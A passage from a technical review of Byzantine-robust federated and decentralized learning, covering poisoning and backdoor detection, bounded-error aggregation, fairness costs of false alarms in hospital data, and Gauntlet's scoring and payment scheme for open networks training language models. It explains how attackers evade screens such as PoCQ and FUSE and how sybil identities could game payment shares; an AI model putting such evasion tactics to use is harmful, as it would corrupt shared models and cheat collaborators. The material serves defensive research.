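The claim about distance tests is that they cannot discriminate perfectly, so some harmful update will get through. It does not establish how much harm the attacker can do in total. The proven guarantee for CS+, the clipping rule of Gaucher and colleagues, easily covers two attackers among 20 fully linked participants ($4b = 8$, while $\mu_2 = 18$ for the 18 honest participants). Raynal and Troncoso did not test CS+, and they kept the radius of ClippedGossip fixed in most of their tests, although honest models usually become more alike during training. The failure of three rules is therefore weak evidence that every distance rule would fail as badly.

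The claim about behaviour tests has a larger gap. In the 2024 version, the theorem is that a participant's success in one game is proportional to its success in the other, but the sketched proof shows only that both depend, possibly to different degrees, on how representative the participant's data are. The derivation above requires the examples to be representative for every possible model, but a participant only has to judge the few models it receives, which takes far less data than training a good one.

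For example, a clinic with 200 scans that it has not used for training can usually measure a model's accuracy to within about six percentage points. If the accuracy of a neighbour's model drops from 80% to 50%, the clinic will notice, although 200 scans may be far too few to train a useful model. This works only if the clinic's scans resemble everyone else's. If the clinic never sees children, even a million scans of adults won't reveal that a model has become useless for children. Recognising harmful updates is therefore much harder for participants with narrow data than for those with a small but representative sample.

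The same point affects how to interpret the 31.5% and 36.9% figures. Ten per cent of MNIST is about 6,000 images, enough to measure a good model's error rate to within about half a percentage point on images the participant has not trained on. The neighbours were honest and held similar amounts of data, so many of the "harmful" updates were probably only slightly worse than the reference, and accepting them would have done little damage. Raynal and Troncoso expect a deliberate attacker to get many more updates accepted. That seems right for an attacker who damages the model only on inputs the participant cannot test, but one who ruins it on ordinary digits should be easier to catch than an honest neighbour whose updates are slightly below average.

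The argument may even be too optimistic about backdoors. Under its definition, an update is harmful only if it scores badly on the whole task, but a backdoored model scores well if its trigger is rare. A participant who knew the task perfectly could therefore win the first game and still accept the backdoor.

The attacker in the distance experiments was also well informed. State override works best if the attacker sees all of the victim's other incoming updates before sending its own. In a sparse network, the attacker may have no link to the victim's other neighbours. The protocol can also make everyone commit to an update before anyone reveals theirs, as *PoCQ* does. But an attacker can use estimates from earlier rounds instead, and according to Raynal and Troncoso this weakens the attack only slightly.

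The ranking of defences can reverse when attackers are weaker. In the research mentioned earlier, plain averaging withstood wrong labels better than robust rules did. Peng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks*, argue that robust rules are too cautious for such attackers. These rules sacrifice some learning, largely to protect against a worst case that some networks may never face.

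### Bounded error without identification

Another answer, suggested by the theory of robust aggregation, is that participants may not need to recognise harmful updates. *Fine-Tuning Personalization in Federated Learning to Mitigate Adversarial Clients* (Allouah, El Mrini et al., 2024) uses the kind of bound described earlier for MultiKrum, in which the squared distance between the combined result and the honest average is at most a constant $\kappa$ times the variance of the honest updates. The aggregation rule must meet this bound for every group of updates that could be the honest one, so participants don't need to know which group is honest.

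Allouah and colleagues then ask how much a participant should rely on the combined result. They study a simple task in which each participant estimates an average from its own $m$ measurements, and the correct answers differ somewhat between participants. It gives its own estimate a weight of $1-\lambda$ and the robust combination of everyone's estimates a weight of $\lambda$. They derive the $\lambda$ that minimises an upper bound on the error. For a typical honest participant, it simplifies to

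$$\lambda^* = \frac{1}{1+\kappa}\cdot\frac{v}{v+H}$$

where $v$ is the expected squared error of working alone and $H$ is the variance of the correct answers between participants. The first factor falls as attackers become more dangerous, and the second as the data become more heterogeneous.

In the standard setting of their simulations, $v$ is 11.25 and $H$ is 4. With no attackers, $\kappa$ can be 0, and the formula gives the group's estimate a weight of 0.74. In a neighbourhood with three honest updates and one bad one, no rule can guarantee a $\kappa$ below about 0.5, so the weight is at most about 0.49. Bareilles and colleagues proved a $\kappa$ of 5.8 for MultiKrum in such a neighbourhood, which gives a weight of 0.11. These weights are cautious, since real attacks may do less harm than the bounds permit, but they show how little a participant with few neighbours can rely on those neighbours'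 updates if it wants a proven guarantee.

Collaboration can still be worthwhile with many attackers. In a simulation, 150 of 600 participants reversed the signs of what they sent. With the right $\lambda$, the honest participants halved their error compared with working alone, without identifying any attackers. However, the test used a server, a very simple task and one kind of attack, and a participant would have to find the right $\lambda$ without knowing $H$ in advance.

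A participant could look for a suitable value by testing several on its own held-out data. Relying on its own data would be less of a problem here than in Raynal and Troncoso's games, because participants here want a model that works for their own data, not for the whole task. A hospital that treats only adults can fully test whether a model meets that aim. However, it would give up much of what it might have learned about children, and its test would still miss a backdoor.

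ClippedGossip and CS+ have similar guarantees without a server. *Topology-Independent Robustness of the Weighted Mean under Label Poisoning Attacks* covers rules whose output stays close to some weighted average of the honest models, including the trimmed mean. Here too, the remaining error depends on the worst-placed honest participant. In *Robust and Efficient Collaborative Learning*, each participant collects models from randomly chosen others, and the proof bounds how many attackers a participant is likely to draw. The guarantee holds with heterogeneous data and against attackers who know everything. In tests with up to 20% attackers, accuracy was comparable to that of robust methods in which all participants exchange models with each other.

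The two sides disagree more about what counts as protection than about the mathematics. Bounded-error proofs allow for some influence by an attacker, and Raynal and Troncoso do not show that this influence must be large. In the version of their paper presented in May 2025, they conclude that existing robust rules are unsuitable for high-stakes uses such as medicine and driving. In the 2024 version, they say the risk might be acceptable in advertising.

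Their conclusion about medicine is sound as far as guarantees go. A limit on average error does not protect a particular group of patients, because an attacker could concentrate the permitted error on them. But a hospital that refuses to collaborate also makes wrong diagnoses, possibly more of them. Whether joining is safer depends on how much the shared model improves and how much damage attackers can do, and neither game measures these.

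### Pooling the evidence

Raynal and Troncoso argue that a participant's ability to judge updates is tied to its need to learn, because both depend on the same local data. Neighbours could break this link by testing models for each other. For example, suppose ten participants each know a different digit. If each tests a model on its own digit and announces the result, together they test it on all ten digits, even though each participant still has nine to learn.

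This arrangement relies on honest reports. If only one participant knows the digit 7, nobody can contradict it when it approves a model that misreads every 7. Each part of the task therefore needs several participants who know it, most of them honest. A participant no longer has to know the whole task, but it has to trust most of those who know each part.

*PoCQ* uses no private test data. Four to six assigned peers, called validators, compare each update with others they hold, checking the size of the change in each layer and its overall direction. They publish the numbers behind their votes, so others can recompute much of each vote and identify validators who lie. In one test, with a network of 20 participants classifying images of colon tissue, the system removed all nine lying validators and no honest participants.

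Pooling did not help against attackers who designed their updates to look normal. With four attackers and heterogeneous data, *PoCQ* rejected 93% of updates with added noise and 91% of those with reversed signs, but only 7.5%, 5% and 0% of the updates from three attacks designed to look normal. In the attack it missed completely, the attackers stayed close to the honest average, so their updates matched the common direction much better than honest ones did (a cosine of 0.69, compared with 0.23). Adding witnesses who make the same comparison would only strengthen the agreement to accept these updates.

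The missed updates did little visible damage. Under that attack, accuracy was 77.0% with plain averaging and 76.7% with *PoCQ*, compared with about 77.6% for both without an attack. This fits the idea of bounded error, since an update that must resemble honest ones can do only limited harm in a round. In another test, however, the attackers added noise so weak that *PoCQ* caught only 2% of their updates, and accuracy was 74.7%, almost three points below the run without attackers. *PoCQ* nevertheless argues that there is little to defend against at such noise levels. None of these tests included a backdoor.

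Undetected attackers also gain influence when the system removes other participants. In a test with six lying validators and four careful poisoners, *PoCQ* expelled all six liars but none of the poisoners, and it suspended four honest participants. The poisoners went from four of 20 participants to four of ten, and accuracy fell to 67.7%. The comparison fails once attackers who act alike make up half the network. Accuracy was 77.6% with eight sign-reversing attackers among 20 participants, but it was only 13.2% with ten, because the attackers' direction had then become the normal one.

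Argus is more effective against backdoors because its participants search the model for a trigger instead of relying on distances or ordinary examples. But the search can reconstruct only certain kinds of trigger, so participants need to know roughly what form an attack will take, even if they don't know the task.

A confirmed trigger might also reduce the conflict between robustness and learning. Biswas and colleagues point out that a rejected update may still contain useful information, and suggest using the trigger to remove the backdoor instead of discarding the update. They have not yet tried this. If it worked, a participant could keep what a malicious or infected neighbour had learned about parts of the task that the participant cannot test itself.

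## Which honest participants are mistaken for cheats, and what does it cost them?

A detector that wrongly flags 5% of honest updates may flag different participants in each round, or the same few every time. Everyone occasionally loses a little influence if the errors are spread out. But if the same few are flagged every time, they lose most of their influence, and they are usually the participants whose data differ most from everyone else's.

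Honest participants mistaken for cheats can lose influence on the model. *Fairness in Federated Learning* (Taik, Chehbouni and Farnadi, 2025) also lists damage to their reputation, exclusion from later projects, lost payments and fewer chances to collaborate. Most measurements of these mistakes come from federated learning, but some of the groups studied were no larger than a neighbourhood in a decentralized network.

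### Three meanings of fairness

Taik and colleagues reviewed 121 papers on fairness in federated learning and found that researchers use "fairness" in several senses. Three of these senses matter for detection.

Collaborative fairness means that participants receive rewards, such as money or a better version of the model, in proportion to what they contribute. An honest participant mistaken for a free-rider loses a reward it has earned. Free-riders that go undetected collect rewards without earning them.

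Performance fairness means that the model works about equally well for every participant. Some researchers instead try to make it work as well as possible for the participant for whom it works worst. If a detector keeps rejecting updates from a children's hospital, the model learns little about children and works badly for the hospital's patients.

Group fairness concerns the people the model makes decisions about. For example, a lending model should not turn down reliable borrowers more often because of their sex or race. A bank that serves mostly one minority may send unusual updates, and rejecting those updates can make the model less accurate for that minority at every bank.

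Protecting a system against free-riders can conflict with protecting the people it serves. Almost a third of the papers dealt with collaborative fairness, and Taik and colleagues argue that many of them give priority to protecting the system. A clinic with few patients may receive a weaker model because it contributed little, and its patients then get worse diagnoses.

### Why the same participants keep raising alarms

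Random batches push an honest update off-centre in a different direction each round, but as Bao and He (2022), in *BOBA*, point out, a participant's own mix of data does not change. They study label skew, in which participants hold different proportions of each class but examples of the same class are alike everywhere. Participant $i$'s expected gradient is then

$$\mathbb{E}[g_i] = \sum_{z=1}^{c} p_{iz}\,\gamma_z$$

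where $c$ is the number of classes, $p_{iz}$ is the share of participant $i$'s data in class $z$, and $\gamma_z$ is the average gradient for that class. A participant with an unusual mix is off-centre in every round, in the same direction.

Suppose a detector flags any update with a deviation score above 3, and random batch sampling gives each participant's scores a standard deviation of 1. Nine honest participants with common data score 0 on average, while a tenth, also honest, has rare data and averages 2.5. The detector wrongly flags each of the nine in 0.13% of rounds and the tenth in 31%. The overall false-alarm rate is about 3%, but the tenth participant receives 96% of the false alarms.

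Watching for longer makes this mistake more likely. Averaging each score over 25 rounds would shrink the random part to 0.2 but leave the tenth participant's constant offset of 2.5 unchanged. A detector could then lower its threshold to 1 to catch attackers who use a small constant bias, but it would also flag the honest tenth participant almost every time.

Robust aggregation can favour the same participants round after round even when nobody attacks. In an example by Bao and He, honest updates form two clusters, one for each class, and three robust rules all settle on the larger cluster. The model then learns to assign every example to that cluster's class.

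### Fifty-nine suspects, fewer than ten of them malicious

False alarms matter most when attackers are rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 participants are malicious, and a detector catches 95% of them but wrongly flags 5% of honest participants. On average, it flags 9.5 malicious participants and 49.5 of the 990 honest ones, so only 16% of those it flags are malicious.

The same detector would look much better in a typical experiment. For example, *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (Dou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) makes 30% of participants malicious by default. With that share, the detector would flag 285 malicious participants and 35 honest ones, so 89% of its accusations would be correct.

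A second test helps only if its errors are independent of the first test's errors. If the detector flags only participants who fail two independent tests, it catches about nine malicious participants and two or three honest ones. But if the same 50 honest participants fail both tests because of their data, the detector still flags all 50.

Dou and colleagues compared nine detectors, including two versions of their own, SafeFL. In SafeFL, the server records how the joint model changes over the first 25 or 30 rounds and constructs 100 artificial examples that would produce similar changes in training. It then measures each participant's error on these examples. SafeFL-CL groups the updates by error and rejects all those outside the largest group. A rejected participant loses only that round, because attackers may behave well in some rounds and a permanent ban would also remove honest participants.

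With no attackers present, SafeFL-CL wrongly flagged at most 2% of participants on five image datasets. Two older methods, FLAME and FLDetector, flagged 32% to 48%, and five others flagged between 0% and 26%. SafeFL-ML, the second version of SafeFL, reportedly flagged 1% to 8%. Rates that low are hard to reconcile with its design, which rejects every model whose error is above the median, or about half of them.

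The published error rates under attack also appear to be mislabeled. With 30% of participants malicious, the overall accuracies match these rates only if the false-alarm and miss columns are swapped. If so, SafeFL-CL wrongly flagged 4% to 9% of honest participants under an adaptive attack, not 0% to 3% as the labels indicate. Both ranges are low for such a detector, but they are averages, so they don't show whether the same honest participants were flagged each time.

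### Guessing the number of attackers

Many robust rules need to know how many bad updates to expect. Chen, Zhang and Huang (2025), in *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning*, worked out the cost of a wrong guess. If the true number $f$ is higher than the assumed number $\hat f$, the error can be arbitrarily large. If the guess is high enough, a rule that tolerates $\hat f$ attackers among $n$ participants cannot guarantee a squared error below

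$$\frac{\hat f}{n-f-\hat f}$$

times the variance of the honest updates. This limit grows with $\hat f$, so unnecessary caution has a price, and the price is higher when participants hold different data.

Chen and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 photographs with 16 participants and the trimmed mean. Their attackers sent random numbers. The table shows the model's accuracy in per cent.

| Attackers assumed | None present, very uneven data | None present, similar data | Four present, very uneven data | Four present, similar data |
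|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65.6 | 80.2 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 3 | 51.9 | 78.3 | 11.5 | 25.7 |
| 4 | 48.5 | 77.9 | 54.6 | 75.8 |
| 7 | 43.4 | 77.9 | 43.7 | 74.0 |

Underestimating the number of attackers by one ruined the model. Overestimating it did little harm when participants' data were similar, but lowered performance by up to 22 percentage points when the data were very uneven and there were no attackers.

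A participant with three neighbours combines four updates, including its own, and can set a robust rule to tolerate either no attackers or one. If it chooses one and all its neighbours are honest, the formula implies that no rule that tolerates one attacker can guarantee a squared error below a third of the variance.

### Which hospitals lose influence

Most experiments divide a standard dataset artificially among dozens of participants. Malkani (2026), in *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*, used medical data that were already divided among real institutions or regions:

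| Task | Participants | Training records, largest to smallest |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting heart disease | 4 hospitals | Cleveland 199, Hungary 172, a US veterans' hospital (VA) 85, Switzerland 30 |
| Predicting breast cancer survival | 6 regions | Northeast 248, West 164, South 156, Midwest 129, Europe 129, Canada 40 |
| Classifying skin lesions | 6 centres | 9,930, 3,163, 2,691, 1,807, 655, 351 |

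The November 2026 study tested plain averaging and seven robust rules for combining updates on a server. Across 54,214 training runs, each hospital and each pair of hospitals took a turn as the attacker. Some rules don't work in groups this small. To tolerate one attacker, Krum needs at least five participants, and Bulyan, which combines Krum with trimming, needs at least seven.

Malkani measured each hospital's influence on the combined update when nobody attacked, relative to its nominal share. A value of 1 means the hospital had its full share. The table shows which hospitals had the least influence when all counted equally. The skin centres are numbered from 0, the largest. Centred clipping is the server version of the clipping described earlier.

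| Rule | Heart disease | Breast cancer | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | Switzerland, 0.49 | South, 0.64 | Centre 0, 0.48 |
| Trimmed mean | Switzerland, 0.49 | South, 0.80 | Centre 0, 0.63 |
| Geometric median | Switzerland, 0.66 | West, 0.40 | Centre 0, 0.43 |
| Centred clipping | Switzerland, 0.64 | West, 0.87 | Centre 0, 0.83 |
| Krum | not possible | South, 0.00 | Centre 0, 0.00 |
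| MultiKrum | not possible | West, 0.58 | Centre 3, 0.00 |

The first four rules gave less influence to hospitals whose updates lay further from the rest, and these were not always the smallest hospitals. On the heart data, Switzerland's update was the furthest away, but on the other two tasks, larger institutions tended to be further away. Krum chose the update from Canada, which had 40 patients, more than four times as often as it would have if it had chosen each hospital equally often. With Krum, the model's score for ranking patients by survival was 69, compared with 82 under plain averaging.

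Participants that lost influence did not always get a worse model. On the heart data, the median halved Switzerland's influence, but accuracy at the worst-served hospital rose from 66.6% to 69.8%. On the skin data, the geometric median raised the smallest centre's accuracy from 76.6% to 91.3%, while average performance fell by about five points. Centred clipping reduced performance the least of the defences, by at most 0.2 points on the cancer and skin data, and it did better than plain averaging on the heart data.

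An attack whose updates stayed within the normal spread of honest ones did more harm under some robust rules than under plain averaging. On the heart data, it lowered accuracy at the worst-served honest hospital by 9.5 points under the median and hardly at all under plain averaging. It lowered average accuracy less than the other attacks did, so someone watching only the average could easily have missed it.

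### When one hospital holds most of the data

Giving larger hospitals more weight improved average performance under plain averaging in all three tasks, but with a median it can remove a small hospital's influence entirely. A weighted median sorts the hospitals' values for each parameter, adds up their weights from the lowest value, and picks the value at which the total reaches half. In the heart data, Switzerland holds 6.2% of the records, and the other shares are 40.9%, 35.4% and 17.5%. Switzerland's 6.2% never brings the total to 50%, whichever hospitals come before it. The weighted median therefore never picks Switzerland's value, and Malkani measured its influence as zero. Accuracy at the worst-served hospital fell to 58.8%, compared with 63.0% under a weighted average.

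When one hospital holds more than half the data, its weight always takes the running total past 50%, so the weighted median is always its value. Centre 0 holds 53.4% of the skin images, so it alone determined the model. Accuracy at the second-largest centre was 43.1% under the weighted median, compared with 74.3% under a weighted average. The other five centres would have lost at most 0.7 points by withdrawing their data, since their updates already had no effect. When centre 0 attacked, the weighted median was its malicious update, and accuracy fell to about 12%, close to random guessing.

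The same could happen in a decentralized network if participants set mixing weights by data size and combine models with a weighted median. A participant that held more than half the data in its neighbourhood would always keep its own model, and its smaller neighbours would always copy it. Malkani assumed that hospitals report their data sizes truthfully, but a malicious hospital could gain the same control by exaggerating its own.

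### Damage from the attack, or from missing data?

When a large hospital attacks, the others lose its honest data as well as suffering from its bad updates. Malkani separated the two effects by repeating each run without that hospital and without an attack. The remaining hospitals trained on exactly the same batches (except under one attack that used random noise). For the same honest hospitals, the total change is then

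$$\underbrace{M_{\text{attacked}} - M_{\text{clean}}}_{\text{total change}} = \underbrace{M_{\text{absent}} - M_{\text{clean}}}_{\text{missing data}} + \underbrace{M_{\text{attacked}} - M_{\text{absent}}}_{\text{attack}}$$

where $M$ is the model's score. The table shows the two parts in percentage points when the largest hospital attacked.

| Rule | Heart: missing data | Heart: attack | Skin: missing data | Skin: attack |
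|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | −8.2 | −7.2 | −10.6 | −8.5 |
| Median | −19.1 | +0.3 | −7.5 | −3.8 |
| Centred clipping | −19.0 | −1.2 | −10.4 | −2.9 |
| Median, weighted by size | −4.5 | −4.3 | −11.4 | −25.1 |
| Centred clipping, weighted by size | −3.1 | −11.1 | −15.6 | −16.1 |

The unweighted median's total loss on the heart data is almost 19 points. Nearly all of that comes from losing Cleveland's patients, and no defence can replace them. The weighted median's loss on the skin data, by contrast, comes mostly from the attack.

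The runs without a hospital also show how much accuracy would be lost if a false alarm were permanent. If a detector wrongly excluded Cleveland and the other hospitals used the median, their accuracy would fall by the same 19 points. The excluded hospital may lose even more. A model trained without Hungary's data was up to 34 points less accurate on Hungary's patients, and the largest such loss on the skin data was 42 points. These figures may overstate the net loss, because an excluded hospital might do better by training alone than by using a model trained without its data.

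The models in these tests were simple, and the cancer test data included only 32 deaths, so the regional results for that task are uncertain. But each group had four to six participants, about as many as a participant and its neighbours in decentralized learning, so the results are more relevant to that setting than those of most server experiments.

### Screens that recognise unusual data

A screen can spare honest but unusual participants if it is designed around what their updates look like. BOBA, the method of Bao and He, relies on every honest update under label skew being roughly a mixture of class gradients. The server first finds the flat surface on which most of the updates lie. It then uses a few labelled examples from each class to estimate each participant's mixture, and rejects updates whose estimated mixture has a strongly negative share of some class.

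Suppose there are two classes, with gradients (1, 0) and (0, 1). Three participants hold mostly the first class, and their updates average (0.9, 0.1). A fourth holds only the second class and sends (0, 1), while an attacker sends (1.5, −0.5). The attacker is 0.85 from the majority's average and the honest fourth participant is 1.27 from it, so a distance test would reject the honest participant before the attacker. BOBA treats each update as a mix of the two classes. The honest update is a possible mix, with 0% of the first class and 100% of the second, but the attacker's would require 150% of the first and −50% of the second, which is impossible.

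This protection does not extend to every rare participant. Bao and He's condition implies that if there are $f$ attackers, more than $f$ honest participants must hold each class. Even with a single attacker, the guarantee does not cover a hospital that is the only participant with cases of some disease. An attacker can also imitate an honest participant's mixture and shift the average towards the classes it prefers.

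Performance fairness creates another problem, because it can make honest updates look like attacks. In q-fair learning, participants for whom the model works badly get more influence. Each multiplies its update $\Delta_i$ by a power of its loss $F_i$:

$$u_i = F_i^{\,q}\,\Delta_i$$

With $q = 1$, a participant whose loss is 2 doubles its update, and one whose loss is 0.5 halves it. If their original updates were equally long, the first participant's update is now four times as long as the second's. A test of length cannot distinguish the first participant from an attacker who quadruples a bad update, and the server receives only the product $u_i$.

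*FUSE* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) screens updates in this setting. The server holds 20 labelled examples per class and uses them to calculate the direction in which each class would push the model. It then finds the non-negative coefficients for these directions that best reproduce the participant's update. In BOBA, the coefficients should sum to 1, but here they should sum to $F_i^q$. FUSE first rejects updates whose sum is far above the median. It then rejects the updates that the class directions reproduce least accurately, until it reaches its allowed number of rejections.

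The main tests added four attackers to ten honest participants in each round. Sun and colleagues measured the percentage of malicious updates that each screen rejected. They did the same for honest updates with losses in the top 20%, the group that fairness is meant to favour. H-nobs, an older method, screens updates by length. The figures are averages over seven attacks.

| Dataset | H-nobs: honest / malicious | BOBA: honest / malicious | FUSE: honest / malicious |
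|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 35.0 / 63.3 | 0.3 / 27.1 | 0.2 / 98.7 |
| MNIST | 35.7 / 61.1 | 5.6 / 36.8 | 1.7 / 96.1 |
| Handwritten letters and digits | 24.0 / 66.1 | 0.0 / 14.3 | 0.0 / 99.8 |
| News articles | 22.2 / 68.6 | 0.0 / 29.7 | 9.7 / 85.7 |

BOBA spared honest participants but let most attackers through, partly because its model of honest updates does not fit updates scaled in this way. FUSE did far better on both counts, with one exception. On the news articles, its average of 9.7% came entirely from one attack, under which it used all four of its available rejections on honest participants, rejecting 68% of the high-loss honest updates and none of the malicious ones. That attack was mild, lowering accuracy by less than four points.

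Expecting too many attackers has the same effect. In a single run on MNIST, Sun and colleagues kept the limit at four rejections while reducing the true number of attackers from four to none. In the worst case, the share of honest participants' fairness-weighted influence that survived the screen fell from 84% to 61%. Accuracy hardly changed, so monitoring accuracy alone would not reveal this loss.

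Like Bristle, FUSE assumes that examples of a class look alike everywhere. An attacker who knows the method can send an update whose mixture and size both look plausible. Such an attack lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 82.4% to 65.6%.

### When attackers target fairness

An attacker may try to make a model discriminate while keeping it accurate. *Fairis* (Trivedi, Kaaniche and colleagues, 2026) studies this for banks that train a model jointly. It measures bias as the gap between two groups in how often people who should receive a positive decision get one. If the model approves 90% of reliable male borrowers and 60% of reliable female ones, the gap is 0.3.

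In Fairis, each bank reports the gap $\mathcal F_k$ that its model shows on its own data, and the server gives it the weight

$$\omega_k = \frac{\eta - \mathcal F_k}{\sum_j (\eta - \mathcal F_j)}$$

where $\eta$ is slightly more than 1. With $\eta = 1.01$, three banks with gaps of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.6 get weights of 0.41, 0.41 and 0.18. A larger gap always means less weight, but never zero, so no bank's customers disappear from the model entirely. The server also clips the updates, because a bank could otherwise make up for a small weight by sending a huge update.

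Trivedi and colleagues tested this with three banks, one of them malicious. On credit card records from Taiwan, the attacker stayed within about four percentage points of its normal accuracy, and Fairis cut its weight by up to 54% compared with equal weighting. On US census records, Fairis gave the attacker slightly more than equal weight at all but the strongest attack setting. The honest banks' models had larger gaps than the attacker's, so Fairis penalized the honest banks instead.

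That failure suggests a likely false alarm in real lending. A bank whose records reflect past discrimination may train honestly and still report a large gap. Fairis reduces the bank's influence without labelling it a cheat, so the bank's customers count for less in the shared model.

The method also relies on banks to report their gaps honestly, so an attacker can regain its full weight by reporting zero. Even honest reports can be misleading, as in a case Trivedi and colleagues constructed where every bank's gap is zero but the gap across all customers is 0.98, because the banks approve people at very different rates and serve different mixes of the two groups.

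### What neighbours can do differently

All these experiments used a server that sees every update, so the numbers may not carry over to decentralized networks, though most of the mechanisms do. There, each participant judges its neighbours' updates against its own reference. A children's hospital may look strange to a cancer centre but normal to another children's hospital, so one false alarm need not cut it off. But if all its neighbours treat adults, they may all reject it, which also harms participants that relied on it for a connection. BOBA and FUSE would be hard to run locally because they need labelled examples from every class, which a participant with narrow data doesn't have.

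Down-weighting is the mildest remedy. In the hospital study, centred clipping left the least influential hospital with 64% to 87% of an equal share of influence. But down-weighting also leaves attackers some influence, and the earlier tests of clipping showed that this makes it a poor defence against backdoors.

Probation gives a participant time to recover from a chance error, but it doesn't help one whose data is unusual. The participant in the earlier example, who is wrongly flagged in 31% of rounds, would last about 24 rounds on average under Argus's rule, which ejects a neighbour after a short run of rejections. SafeFL never ejects anyone, so the same participant could stay indefinitely but would lose almost a third of its updates.

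An appeal can help if it uses different evidence from the original test. Suppose all 59 suspects in the base-rate example appeal, and the appeal clears 90% of the honest ones and 10% of the malicious ones. About five honest and nine malicious participants remain, so most of those still accused are guilty. But such evidence is hard to find. A participant could show its neighbours some of its data, which would reduce its privacy, or ask someone with similar data to vouch for it. If nobody else has similar data, it can only show its own. Malicious participants can also present false data or ask accomplices to vouch for them.

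When an honest participant's updates are rejected, a personal model reduces the harm to its own users. Bao and He mention Ditto, a method in which each participant trains its own model alongside the shared one. In D-PSGD, every participant already has its own model and could rely on it more heavily when its neighbours reject its updates. A hospital with rare cases could then keep treating its patients with a model that recognises those cases. This doesn't help a patient with the same rare disease at another hospital, whose model never learned from those cases.

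## How do open networks that train language models check strangers' work?

An open training network lets anyone with suitable computers join, and pays participants in a digital currency for updates that improve a shared language model. The model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Participants bring computing power and usually train on the same public text, so their data differ much less than hospitals' data do. This also avoids much of the conflict that Raynal and Troncoso described, because a validator, which scores other participants' work, can hold as much of the data as anyone and judge updates well, yet still need help with computing power.

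Open networks also let one person join many times, because nobody checks who registers. Participants can read each other's updates, so one of them can copy a good update and try to get paid for it.

Compression also makes updates harder to examine. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheme that divides most of the changes in a model into blocks of 4,096. A participant sends only the 64 largest changes in each block, using 2 bits for each value and 12 for its position. This reduces a block from 131,072 bits to 896, a factor of 146. The participant saves what it did not send and adds most of it to its next update, so an update contains leftovers from earlier rounds that a validator cannot see. Detectors based on parameter statistics would have to work with these partial updates.

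### How Gauntlet scores an update

*Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2025) introduced Gauntlet, a scoring system that runs on Bittensor, a blockchain with its own currency. Gauntlet mainly checks whether an update improves the model, and participants can produce the update however they choose.

All participants start each round with the same model. They train on their own machines and upload a compressed update to cloud storage that everyone can read. The upload must arrive during a short window at the end of the round, which leaves little time to copy somebody else's. Each participant also sends two values from each table of parameters in its current model.

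The validator runs cheap checks on many participants. It looks for missing or late updates and wrong formats, and uses the extra values to test whether a participant has the current model:

$$\text{SyncScore} = \frac{1}{\alpha N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left|\theta_i^{\text{validator}} - \theta_i^{\text{participant}}\right|$$

Here $N$ is the number of values sent and $\alpha$ is the learning rate. In Gauntlet's first large run, the network used only the sign of each combined change, so every parameter moved up or down by $\alpha$ in each round. The score therefore estimates how many rounds apart the two models are. If $\alpha$ is 0.0004 and the values differ by 0.002 on average, the score is 5, which is above the limit of 3. This test catches participants with outdated models, but a free-rider can pass it by downloading the current model.

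The main test is expensive, so the validator applies it to only a few participants per round. It measures how much participant $p$'s update $\Delta_p$ lowers the loss on a random sample $D$ of the training data:

$$\text{LossScore}_p(D) = L(\theta, D) - L(\theta - \beta\Delta_p, D)$$

The step size $\beta$ is smaller than the normal learning rate, because a single update is noisier than the average of many. The score is the drop in loss, so if the loss falls from 2.500 to 2.496, the score is 0.004. A harmful update tends to raise the loss and get a negative score.

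These scores vary a lot between rounds even when a participant behaves the same way. The validator therefore ranks the participants it tested in the same round and feeds the ranking into OpenSkill, a rating system for multiplayer games. A participant's rating rises when it outranks others, especially highly rated ones.

A copied update could still get a high rating, so Gauntlet assigns each participant its own portion of the data in every round. The validator compares the improvement on the assigned data with the improvement on random data, and updates a running average $\mu_p$:

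$$\mu_p \leftarrow \gamma\mu_p + (1-\gamma)\,\text{sign}\big(\text{LossScore}_p(D_p^{\text{assigned}}) - \text{LossScore}_p(D^{\text{random}})\big)$$

The sign is +1 if the update helped more on the assigned data and −1 if it helped more on the random data. A participant who trained on the assigned data should usually get +1, while one who copied an update should get +1 and −1 about equally often.

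Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.9 and honest participants get +1 in 80% of tests. Their $\mu$ then settles around 0.6 and typically fluctuates by 0.18, while a copier's $\mu$ fluctuates around 0 by about 0.23. The difference becomes clear after a few dozen tests, which take more than a hundred rounds if the validator tests only one participant in five each round.

The test shows that the assigned data influenced the update, but it doesn't measure how much work the participant did. A free-rider might train briefly on the assigned data, then send the result mixed with an update downloaded from another participant. FRIDA's cosine test has a similar weakness.

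### From scores to payment

Gauntlet multiplies a participant's rating by $\mu_p$ to get their score $s_p$. Each time a participant fails a quick check, the validator multiplies $\mu_p$ by 0.75, so five failures reduce a positive score by about three quarters. If $\mu_p$ is negative, the penalty moves it closer to zero and slightly improves the score.

The validator then turns the scores into shares of the payment:

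$$x_p = \frac{(s_p - s_{\min})^2}{\sum_k (s_k - s_{\min})^2}$$

where $s_{\min}$ is the lowest score. With scores of 0, 10 and 20, the participants get 0%, 20% and 80%. Lidin and colleagues squared the scores to discourage people from splitting their computers among several identities. Someone with ten graphics processors (GPUs), for example, should earn more by using them together to produce one good update.

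Squaring scores discourages a participant from splitting into several identities only if scores fall enough when computing power is divided. When the lowest score is zero, splitting one identity into two roughly breaks even if each keeps 71% of the original score, because $2 \times 0.71^2$ is about 1. With ten identities, each needs to keep only 32%. Ratings depend on rank, so a participant with half the computing power may well keep more than half its score, but the paper does not measure how scores change with computing power.

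Subtracting the lowest score also gives some participants a reason to register a useless identity. Suppose three participants score 10, 12 and 20. Their shares are 0%, 4% and 96%. If the participant who scored 12 adds an idle identity with a score of 0, the original three shares become 16%, 22% and 62%. In a large network, somebody will usually have a score near zero already, but an identity that deliberately earned a negative score could have the same effect.

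Payment and influence on the model are separate. In the first large run, the validator combined only the updates from the 15 highest-scoring participants and gave them equal weight. It also scaled all the updates to the same length so nobody could dominate the result by sending enormous numbers. A malicious participant who reached the top 15 would therefore have 1/15 of the weight before the network kept only the sign of each combined change.

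### The 1.2-billion-parameter run

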